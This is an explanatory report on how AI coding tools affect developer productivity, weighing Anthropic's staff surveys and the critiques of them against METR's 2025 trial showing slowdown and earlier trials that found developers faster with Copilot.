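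Anthropic posted the survey in internal chat channels, where 68 people responded, and messaged another 207 people directly. Of those, 64 (31%) responded, a much higher rate than METR's. But the answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their own company's product.

In the same publication, Anthropic observed that the conditions METR associated with the slowdown in the 2025 trial, such as large codebases that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, resemble those of the tasks Anthropic employees say they do not delegate. It suggested that the reported gains might therefore reflect skill in choosing what to give to Claude. But developers in the trial could also choose not to use AI when they did not expect it to help, which weakens this explanation.

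Anthropic included two smaller surveys, each with fewer than 20 respondents, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and the one for Opus 4.6, *System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a company reports its tests of a model. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the results for Opus 4.6. In that survey, 16 employees estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. One very high estimate can greatly raise the mean of such a small group. If only one person answered 700%, the mean for the other 15 was about 115%.

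### The fourfold figure

The next poll produced the number that people quote most. In March 2026, Anthropic asked employees about Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had not released to the public. Anthropic first reported the result in that model's system card as a geometric mean "on the order of 4×", adding that it took this seriously and that it matched the company's own experience. (To find the geometric mean of 130 answers, one multiplies them together and takes the 130th root. A few huge answers raise it less than they would raise an ordinary average.)

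Greenblatt objected in his Redwood Research post that outsiders could not tell what had increased fourfold, how Anthropic had run the survey, or how much the company believed the result. He considered a serial labor acceleration of 4 very unlikely. He guessed, with low confidence, that it was about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

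Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe in a fourfold serial labor acceleration, his median forecast for the full automation of coding would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years. He asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent on it, and to say plainly if the survey had been a low-effort exercise.

Anthropic soon published much of this information in its *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026). The survey was an informal poll on Slack, the company's chat system, in which employees estimated how much AI systems had accelerated their output over the past week compared with having no access to any model. The options were 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, and 20 or more times. In the poll's example, 1.25 meant producing 25% more on core team projects that would have gone ahead with or without AI. A quick estimate was enough. People who had not made meaningful use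 of Mythos Preview were told to skip the question, and 130 employees chose to answer.

The question was worded better than Greenblatt had reason to fear, because Anthropic tried to exclude the dashboards and small tools that inflate uplift on new tasks by asking only about projects that would have happened anyway. However, this limit appeared in an example attached to a quick poll, and some respondents may have overlooked it. The question also covered each person's own output on core projects, whereas serial labor acceleration covers everything the whole staff does. Someone who spends half the day coding and now codes four times as fast is only 1.6 times as fast overall. If many respondents were thinking mainly of the work that AI had sped up most, an answer of 4 would be compatible with a figure close to Greenblatt's estimate.

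The answer options also started at 1, so nobody could report a slowdown, and they did not include 4. Yet Anthropic wrote in its June essay that the median respondent had estimated about four times as much output. With 130 responses, the median would be 4 only if exactly 65 people had chosen 3 or less and the next answer up was 5. Anthropic may have interpolated between 3 and 5, or it may have reported the geometric mean as a median.

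In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic described the poll as somewhat useful for tracking changes over time but said it was very uncertain about the figure itself. It did not expect quick answers to such a question to be reliable, especially since the kinds of work employees do have changed as models have improved. In June it wrote that the true uplift in March was probably "somewhat lower", because many respondents might not have thought about possible biases or the details of the question, and METR had shown that developers can overestimate their gains. It still found the overall claim plausible and believed that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

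It is unclear how much lower "somewhat lower" means. An uplift of 3 would fit the phrase, while Greenblatt's guess would fit less easily, if both refer to the same thing. Anthropic has answered his question about the wording of the poll but has not given its own estimate of serial labor acceleration.

### Using a survey to rule out a risk

Anthropic has also used staff surveys to argue that its models are not yet capable enough to pose a particular danger. In a February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe would be very low if Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

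METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds that the survey gives little evidence for it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Only the second estimate would support a claim of very low risk. The label on the question's table referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which might have encouraged people to understate what the model could do. METR also doubts that people can judge the upper limits of a model they have not used for long.

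Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but warned that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Following up only on answers that imply high risk can also shift the result in only one direction.

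Anthropic then stated in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would be more accurate to say that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote a second version of its review on that basis.

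METR agreed that the risk was low, but based this on other evidence. By then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any key field of research, and METR had run its own tests.

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview's strengths and limitations. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of reaching that level after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. The answer options still grouped all chances below 50% together. Anthropic reported that about 13 of the 18 thought Mythos Preview could already manage a day-long task by itself. These answers are compatible with a large productivity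 gain, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to do their jobs.

A large productivity gain is good publicity for Claude, while a model that can replace researchers would require Anthropic to produce more comprehensive risk reports. Employees asked about both could therefore overstate the speedup and understate the capability if they have a mild wish to give the company a convenient answer.

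### Comparing surveys with each other and with trials

| When | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic employees | Productivity with Claude | 1.5 times (mean) |
| By February 2026 | 16 Anthropic employees | Productivity with Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic employees | Output on core projects with Mythos Preview | About 4 times (geometric mean) |
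| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Speed | 3 times (median) |
| February to April 2026 | The same 349 workers | Value | 1.4 to 2 times (medians) |

Anthropic's figures rise steeply, and better models probably explain part of the increase. But the company changed the question and the type of average between surveys, and different people answered, so the figures cannot show how fast the true gain grew. The March poll and METR's survey are closer in time, but the two groups of respondents also used different models and estimated different things.

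Survey results are even harder to compare with trial results. Surveys have tended to give larger gains than experiments, but METR points out that most of the relevant experiments, apart from its own in 2025, date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. The tools changed so much in between that an early trial with a 20% gain and a recent survey with a threefold gain could both be right. METR knows of only one study, its 2025 trial, that measured the same quantity in the same people by both survey and experiment.

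The perception gap from that trial can't reliably correct later surveys, because the result depends on how the gap is expressed. Treating it as a factor of about 1.5 in speed reduces Anthropic's fourfold figure to 2.7. Treating it as an error of 39 percentage points in time (from 20% less to 19% more) raises the time needed from 25% of the original to 64%, a speedup of only 1.6. The trial gives no reason to prefer either correction. The error may also have changed since people began using agents, which leave them with less direct experience of how long the work would take by hand.

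### METR's advice on better surveys

METR recommends that AI companies surveying their staff define the central question carefully and ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking the company's managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers about employees than the employees would give about themselves. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who understand and have thought about the different definitions of uplift, even if they are not representative. Managers may know more about the value of the work but are less likely to know how long it took.

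METR recommends that surveys about what a model can do use neutral wording, include more respondents, and let them choose any percentage, or at least offer an option such as "less than 1%". It also wants companies to state how long respondents had used the model and what kind of access they had.

METR would shorten its questionnaire, since many participants complained of fatigue, and give it to the same people again later to compare the gain they forecast for 2027 with the gain they report then. It would also change the salary question by asking employers what compensation they would accept for their staff to lose AI, and by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. People would then have a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost access could compare their guesses with a month of real work without AI.

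## The 2025 trial in which experienced developers were slower with AI

METR had run an earlier trial that withheld AI from developers for individual tasks rather than for a whole month. Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues paid 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on their own projects, with a little under half of the tasks done without AI. They asked the programmers before and after how much AI affected their speed. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, and people have disagreed since then about how to interpret this result.

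### The developers, their tasks and their tools

The researchers wanted people who knew their projects thoroughly, so they approached their own contacts and active contributors to popular open-source projects. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and about 20 qualified. On average, the 16 developers in the final data had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The average project was about ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code. The projects included the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, the main Haskell compiler, and jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript.

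The developers chose tasks they wanted to do anyway, and broke long ones into pieces of two hours or less where they could. After they made their forecasts, random assignment put 136 tasks in the group with AI and 110 in the group without, a difference that could well be due to chance.

For the tasks with AI, METR offered developers a subscription to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and coding agent. In a half-hour call, the researchers made sure that each developer could prompt the agent, accept its changes and undo them. Developers could use any AI tool, but they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models for programming. On the remaining tasks, they could use search engines but not chatbots, agents or AI autocomplete.

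METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The researchers decided against a bonus for each finished task because it might have led developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. An hourly rate gives developers no reason to hurry, but this would distort the comparison only if they dawdled more in one condition than in the other. They could conceivably have dawdled more with AI, while waiting for an agent to finish.

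Developers reported only the time they spent actively working, first until they submitted the work for review and then on any changes the reviewer requested. They did not count time spent waiting for a reviewer. They also usually recorded their screens, so the researchers could check the reported times and whether developers had followed the rules.

### How the times became a slowdown of 19%

If one simply compares the average times, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the draw had happened to give AI slightly harder work. Before it took place, the developers had forecast that the tasks in the AI group would take 116 minutes on average if done by hand, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, an equation fitted to all the tasks at once:

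log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The δ term accounts for how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and β is the remaining difference in log time between tasks with and without AI that have the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which makes the ratio 1.19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, or from 0.98 to 0.72 times the speed without AI.

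The difference in difficulty explains only part of the drop from 34% to 19%. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the two average forecasts gives about 1.22, or 22%. The rest of the drop probably comes from the logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long tasks.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to how much statistical modelling the trial relies on. The usual analysis of a randomized trial assumes that treating one unit does not affect the result for another, and Recht writes that this assumption fails here. Each developer did tasks with and without AI, in an order they chose, so a frustrating session with an agent could slow the next task, and something learned while working without AI could speed up a later task with it. Three other versions of the regression gave similar results, and the simplest comparison gave a larger slowdown, so the regression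 did not create the effect. But these checks would not detect one task affecting another, and it is hard to say whether such effects would increase or reduce the measured slowdown.

The interval also depends on how the analysis treats the developers. It became somewhat wider when the researchers repeatedly resampled the 16 developers, and then the tasks within each developer's set. The lower end of the original interval was only 2%, so the wider one may include zero.

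### Everybody expected the opposite

| | Change in task time with AI | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before each task | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The outside experts knew how the trial worked and which projects were in it, and METR paid them more for accurate forecasts. Their forecasts were even further off than those of the developers, who knew their own code.

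The developers gave their second estimate after finishing, as a single multiple for all their tasks. Although they had recorded their forecasts and working times throughout, hardly any of them could have spotted a 19% difference in their own records, because each had only about 15 tasks and forecasts can miss by an hour or more.

METR (2025) considers the evidence for this perception gap stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, because the confidence interval comes close to zero but stays far from the speedups people forecast or believed they had. METR even considered titling its main graph "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The reported interval puts zero effect about 2.2 standard errors from the estimate (a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation), and the 20% saving that the developers believed in about five standard errors away. A slowdown is therefore likely, and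 it is very unlikely that these developers were right about their own speed.

The developers could tell which tasks suited AI better than others, but they overrated it on nearly all of them. Their time forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 both with and without AI. On the third of tasks where they expected AI to help most, they were no slower with it, and the slowdown was largest where they expected it to help least.

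### Where the time went

The researchers had people label 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. After they removed faulty recordings and those that disagreed with the reported times, 74 tasks remained. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Their screens also showed no activity for a somewhat larger share of the time.

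Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on tasks with AI, and waiting took about 4%. These can't explain the whole slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, they add up to about 15 minutes, but the extra activities must account for the 19 minutes lost plus whatever time AI saved on writing and searching. Prompting and idle time presumably make up the rest. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) reports, citing the study's authors, that the breakdown also omits many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, partly because short videos are cheaper to label.

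Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and Newman gives the figure as 39%. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding it all and writing the code by hand. Accepted suggestions also took work. Every developer reported having to modify AI code, 56% said they often made major changes, and 75% read every line.

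The maintainer of jsdom, who took part in the trial, later said he had forecast one hour for writing a large batch of tests, but with AI it took more than four. The agent did not follow conventions visible in neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. He refined his prompt until the agent wrote three or four good tests in a row, but then it would begin making mistakes, and he had to start a new session and paste the prompt in again. The agent also did badly at turning web browser standards into code because it tended to use older versions from its training data. In one case it kept adding a constant that was not in the standard.

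He had forecast half an hour for another AI task, investigating slow tests, but it also took more than four hours. He decided that he could not tell from single cases whether he had just been unlucky. Both jobs might have taken even longer by hand, and some of his forecasts for tasks without AI were also far off.

### The five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and judged that five probably contributed.

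One of the five causes is the developers' optimism. Nobody had to use AI, so developers who wanted to finish quickly should have stopped using it when they noticed it was slowing them down, and the average effect should have been no worse than zero. But they believed it was helping, so they kept using it. Optimism explains only why they continued, so the other four causes are needed to explain why AI slowed them down.

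The developers knew their code extremely well, so AI could add little. The slowdown was greater on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced, and on tasks they could do without consulting documentation. They reported more benefit on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or submits code) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours.

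The projects were also large and complicated. One agent made changes in unrelated parts of the code, which the developer then had to find and remove. A related cause is that much of what matters in an old project is not written down. One developer gave the example of a line that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which a model without the data could not account for. The remaining cause is the unreliable output described above.

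The evidence for these causes is uneven. Comparisons between kinds of task use small samples, and familiarity ratings exist only for the second half of the tasks. Some of the developers' comments answered leading questions. The authors call this part of their analysis speculative and warn against relying too much on any single piece of it.

### What they ruled out

Six explanations for the slowdown looked unlikely. One was that developers used AI when it was forbidden or didn't use it when it was allowed. Recordings showed the first in 3 of 54 tasks and the second in about 16% of tasks. Both would make the two groups more alike, which could hide an effect but not create one. The researchers also rejected the idea that developers had used outdated models.

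For the other four explanations, they recalculated the result with different data or assumptions:

| Change to the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| None (main estimate) | 19% |
| Comparing average times without adjusting for difficulty | 34% |
| Leaving out 25 early tasks that used another method of random assignment | 20% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Leaving out developers who failed to get to some of their tasks | 21% |
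| Length of the screen recording instead of the reported time | 25% |
| Extreme assumptions about later changes to unreviewed work | 14% and 23% |

(The figure from recordings covers fewer tasks. On those same tasks, the reported times gave 24%.)

None of these changes turns the slowdown into a speedup. Other subsets change the estimate more. For example, leaving out only the three developers who had failed to complete some tasks without AI raises the estimated slowdown to 42%, which mostly shows how much the result can change when a few people are dropped from such a small group.

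### What remained unclear

The researchers could not confirm or rule out ten other explanations. The most troublesome is that developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it, and if some of that code was useful, the extra time produced extra work of value. But the difference was not statistically significant, and developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if larger tasks explained the slowdown. The researchers also told Newman that they had read through the work and seen little difference, apart from perhaps a few more tests and comments.

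Kwa's later comparison of code per pull request makes it more likely that the increase in code was real, but it does not show whether the extra code was valuable. If the extra code was valuable, the trial overstates the loss in productivity, even if its time measurements are exactly right.

Work done with AI might have been of lower quality. After a review, developers spent 15 minutes on changes to work done with AI and 9 minutes on changes to work done without it. The six-minute difference would be a fair part of the roughly 20 minutes that a 19% slowdown adds to an average task, but it could be due to chance, and the work seemed about equally good.

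Developers knew when they were using AI, so the experiment may have changed how they worked. Developers responsible for 70 of the tasks said they had used AI as they normally would, those with 119 said they had experimented with it, and those with 57 said they had used it as much as possible. Those who used AI normally lost less time, but Newman notes that they still did not gain any. He also considers whether developers worked extra hard without AI to beat it. In that case the slowdown should have faded as the novelty wore off, but it persisted.

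Slow AI responses may have contributed a little to the slowdown, and developers might have got more from the same models by using them differently. Cursor normally had a model generate only a few thousand tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), while another system could have run many attempts in parallel and picked the best. However, earlier trials that found large gains used no more computation than Cursor did.

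### Slower, but feeling faster

The recordings show that developers typed and searched less when they used AI, and supervised, waited and idled more. The recordings can't show how the work felt, and the explanations of why it felt fast are conjecture.

Developers may have mistaken ease for speed, or knowingly accepted a slower pace because the work was easier. Some said that tasks felt like less effort with AI, although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, so they presumably liked something about it. The maintainer of jsdom found repetitive jobs more engaging with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he doesn't think it made them faster. On tasks without AI, he just wrote code he knew well.

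Another participant, Burckhardt, recalls in *Using AI in the development of stdlib* that he told METR AI had made him 20% to 30% faster. He now suspects that he remembered the moments when an agent built a working tool in seconds and forgot the many small corrections that followed. This would be an example of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common or important something is by how easily examples come to mind.

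Suppose an agent takes two minutes to write a function that would have taken 20 by hand, and the developer then spends 25 minutes, scattered over an afternoon, on prompts, checks and fixes. The developer has lost seven minutes but could easily remember saving 18, because the two minutes were a single impressive event and the 25 minutes felt like ordinary programming.

This is plausible and would apply to many other tools, but the trial did not test it. One way to test it would be to ask developers right after each task how they had spent their time, then compare their answers with the recordings.

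### Were there enough developers?

Most critics first object that the trial had only sixteen developers. Burckhardt, who had some reason to want the result to be wrong, defends it because every developer worked both with and without AI and the trial covered 246 tasks. He adds that if AI had really produced a 40% speedup, roughly what the experts forecast, a result this far in the opposite direction would be almost impossible.

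His argument is strong against a large speedup but weaker against a very small gain or no effect, for the reasons given above. The number of tasks also doesn't make 16 maintainers representative of programmers in general. About three quarters of the developers appeared to be slower with AI, but the individual estimates are so noisy that they are very little evidence about any one developer.

### Did they know how to use the tools?

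Nearly all the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) suggested that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than people expect, and that the trial mainly observed developers who were still learning to use them.

Nate Rush, who ran the trial with Becker, replied on the forum that inexperience does not explain why this result was different, because some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools than the trial's developers. Before the results were known, outside reviewers had worried almost only about whether the developers could write good prompts, and most of the developers could. The experts had also forecast large gains even though they knew about the developers' experience. Rush added that long experience with AI might make people worse at working without it.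 A trial with such developers could then find a bigger speedup even if they were no faster with AI than before.

The data give the objection little support over short periods. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as the others. Leaving out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made no clear difference, and developers showed no visible improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Burckhardt and the maintainer of jsdom, both fairly new to Cursor's agent, doubt that inexperience was a major cause. But the trial can't rule out an effect from skills that take hundreds of hours to acquire, as Rush concedes.

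For a while the best evidence for such skills was one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. Willison and others took this as a sign of what practice could achieve. After the paper came out, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. With his tasks included, the estimated gain for the experienced group falls to about zero, though two developers are too few to show whether there is a learning curve.

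Quentin Anthony, another participant, did even better, cutting his task time by 38%. He was one of four developers who were faster with AI, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He recommends starting new chats often, choosing models for their strengths and limiting the time spent on them. This may well be good advice, but his was the best result of 16, and luck probably contributed to it.

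### Were the projects and tasks unusual?

The developers knew their code unusually well, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. Someone with five years on a project works on it very fast, and a huge old codebase with strict standards is difficult for an AI model. This limits how far the result generalizes, but it is no reason to doubt the result in similar situations. Becker and colleagues write that the slowdown is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

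The choice of tasks is harder to assess. Developers said the tasks were typical of their work but on the small side, because they had to split up long jobs. Short, well-defined tasks ought to suit AI, but they also suit an expert who knows exactly which lines to change. The tasks did not include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs. Burckhardt suspects that people keen on AI may have picked tasks that looked suitable for an agent, which should have made AI look better than it was.

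Recruitment could have had the opposite effect, because heavy users of AI may not want to do half their work without it. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that he was unlikely to take part again for this reason.

### Were the tools too early?

Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 came out and when coding agents that work alone for long stretches were barely available. Burckhardt argues that because participants had to record their screens and track their active time on each task, they tended to sit and watch the agent, which he calls supervision mode. He has since switched to Claude Code, which he leaves running in the background while he attends a meeting or reviews a colleague's code. The maintainer of jsdom now thinks he would get more done by writing detailed instructions for all his AI tasks at once and running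 the agents in parallel.

The objection is correct about today's tools, and METR anticipated it. It already had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone as an agent, could often write the core of a solution on some of these projects, though the model typically left out tests or documentation or broke style rules. METR wrote that a significant speedup in the same setting might come soon, and its repeat of the trial with later tools did point towards one, despite serious selection problems. The 19% slowdown is therefore of little use as an estimate for late 2026. The perception gap may have lasted longer, since better models do not obviously make people better at judging their own speed, but the trial can't show whether it did.

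### What the authors said it does not show

In an appendix, Becker and colleagues list six claims for which their trial provides no evidence. The first is that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers; they do not claim that their participants or projects represent most software work. The second is that AI fails to help people in other fields. The third and fourth are that future systems will fail to speed up developers in this same setting, and that nobody could get a speedup there by using existing systems better. The last two are that developers with much more AI experience would see no benefit, and that the 16 participants gained nothing on any of their tasks.

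Most work inside AI companies also falls outside the trial's conditions. Newman suggests that AI is better suited to some of it, such as programming a small training experiment or adding a button to a chatbot. The trial included very little code of this kind. Of the projects the authors could name, two are for building and running large language models, GPT-NeoX and Hugging Face's Transformers library, and together they contributed 12 of the 246 tasks.

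## Randomized trials that found developers faster

Most randomized trials before METR's found that AI sped up programming. In the best-known trial, developers with AI worked more than twice as fast as those without it. These trials tested assistants that complete code or answer questions in a chat window, because coding agents hardly existed yet.

### Timing a small web server

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in the spring of 2022 to write a small web server in JavaScript. The server only had to read a request, given as text, and return the right response, without handling real network traffic. The programmers were done when their code passed twelve automatic tests. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The other 50 could use anything else they liked,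 including web search. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished, after an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. That is 55.8% less time, with a 95% interval from 21% to 89%. The paper reports this as "55.8% faster", but taking 55.8% less time is a speedup of 2.26, with an interval from 1.27 to about 9. The gain was probably substantial, but the trial gives only a rough estimate of its size. All four people who took more than 300 minutes were in the group without Copilot, though the result holds when they are excluded.

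*Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review, found this figure repeated more often than any other productivity number in the works it covers. It also reports that the consultancy McKinsey found similar time savings when more than forty of its developers worked both with and without AI. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment at ANZ Bank, where about 100 people solved Python exercises 42.3% faster with Copilot.

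### Counting pull requests at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work. Three companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before others: Microsoft (1,746 developers, from September 2022), Accenture (320 in Southeast Asia, from July 2023) and an unnamed electronics manufacturer (3,054, in the autumn of 2023). The researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

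Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders five months later raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users would have brought back the selection effect that randomization is meant to remove. The researchers therefore compared everyone with early access to everyone without it, and attributed the whole difference to the extra people who adopted Copilot. For example, if 40% of the invited group adopt the tool and the group as a whole completes 10% more pull requests, the adopters must have completed about 25% more. This method works if an invitation has no effect on people who ignore it, but it magnifies chance differences between the groups along with the tool's effect.

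Across the three companies, adopters completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6% to 46%). When each company was estimated separately, only Microsoft's result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Output was very uneven, and developers completed no pull requests in most weeks.

Accenture had run another trial but abandoned it after a layoff affected 42% of participants. The data on who used Copilot are missing, but under cautious assumptions the estimate is 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21%, with an interval from 2% to 41%.

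Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without relying solely on random assignment, by tracking how developers' output changed when they adopted Copilot. The combined gain was only 6%. At Accenture, this method showed a 53% gain, compared with 18% in the randomized comparison. Adopters evidently differed from other developers in ways that could raise or lower the estimate, although some of the discrepancy may be due to chance.

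The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests. At Accenture, developers compiled their code much more often and a smaller share of attempts succeeded, perhaps because they were accepting suggestions and then checking whether they worked.

### An everyday task at Google

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) timed 96 Google engineers on a task meant to be closer to professional work than a toy web server. The engineers used the company's own tools to add a logging service to ten existing files. Half could use three AI features that completed code, adjusted pasted code and turned written instructions into edits. The engineers didn't know the code beforehand, and the task ended when all tests passed.

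Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others 114. In an analysis of the logarithms of the individual times, the p-value was 0.038. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.)

But by chance, 44% of the AI group coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and people who coded that much were faster on the task anyway. After adjusting for this and other differences, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. A speedup is still the most likely reading, but the trial does not establish one because the interval includes no effect.

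### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured both speed and understanding in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

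The difference in time was not significant (p = 0.391). The blog Engineer's Codex reports median times of about 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, while everyone with AI finished, so the time limit probably hid part of the gain. Shen and Tamkin also chose the number of participants to detect a large difference in quiz scores, and a trial of this size could easily miss a time saving like the one at Google.

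The groups differed more clearly on the quiz, where people who had used AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

Participants used the assistant in different ways. The four who handed over all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four, who repeatedly asked the assistant to check or repair their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the differences may come from the participants themselves rather than from how they used the assistant.

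An earlier pilot with 20 participants had found a significant speedup. Recordings showed that the people without AI kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, which no longer found a clear speedup. The pilot was small enough that its result could have been luck, but much of the speedup may also have come from help that a few lines of instructions could provide.

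### Experiments with coding agents

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either a coding agent or a chatbot that could supply only short, generic snippets. The students had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Those with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code.

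Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started from a more complete game, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues accounted for the quality of the first version. Measuring only the first 50 minutes would have missed this disadvantage.

Since both groups had AI, the experiment can't show how much faster an agent is than working by hand. The same is true of *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), which compares Copilot with the agent OpenHands. The study's 20 participants used both tools and were new to agents, according to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*

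Balepur and colleagues chose not to include a group without AI, partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. That much noncompliance is enough to hide part of any effect.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) states that every productivity study it reviews tested completion or chat tools. This is a slight exaggeration, because developers in METR's 2025 trial had Cursor's agent, but most of the evidence does come from those older tools.

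### Whether others can work with the code

A developer may save time by writing code that takes colleagues longer to work with later. Borg and colleagues tested this in late 2024 with volunteers, most of them professionals. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a Java web application. The median time was 30.7% shorter for those who used AI, but this comparison was not randomized because the researchers had assigned AI to people who said they preferred working with it.

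In the randomized second phase, 75 other developers each extended a solution from the first phase without using AI. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more for the AI-assisted code (p = 0.56), so there is no sign that this code was harder to change, but it could still take substantially longer.

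Much of the uncertainty comes from differences in how people worked. Those who took breaks needed almost three times as long as those who finished in one session, and one enthusiastic participant spent 13 hours on the task. Only a third of the people assigned to this phase submitted a valid solution.

The experiment also covers just one round of changes to a small application. Four AI users in the first phase each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large library. Borg and colleagues found that such code could score well for readability, but they note that upkeep also grows with the size of a codebase.

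### The results on one scale

The table converts each result to a speedup. The conversion for Cui and colleagues assumes that developers worked the same hours and that pull requests contained the same amount of work with and without Copilot.

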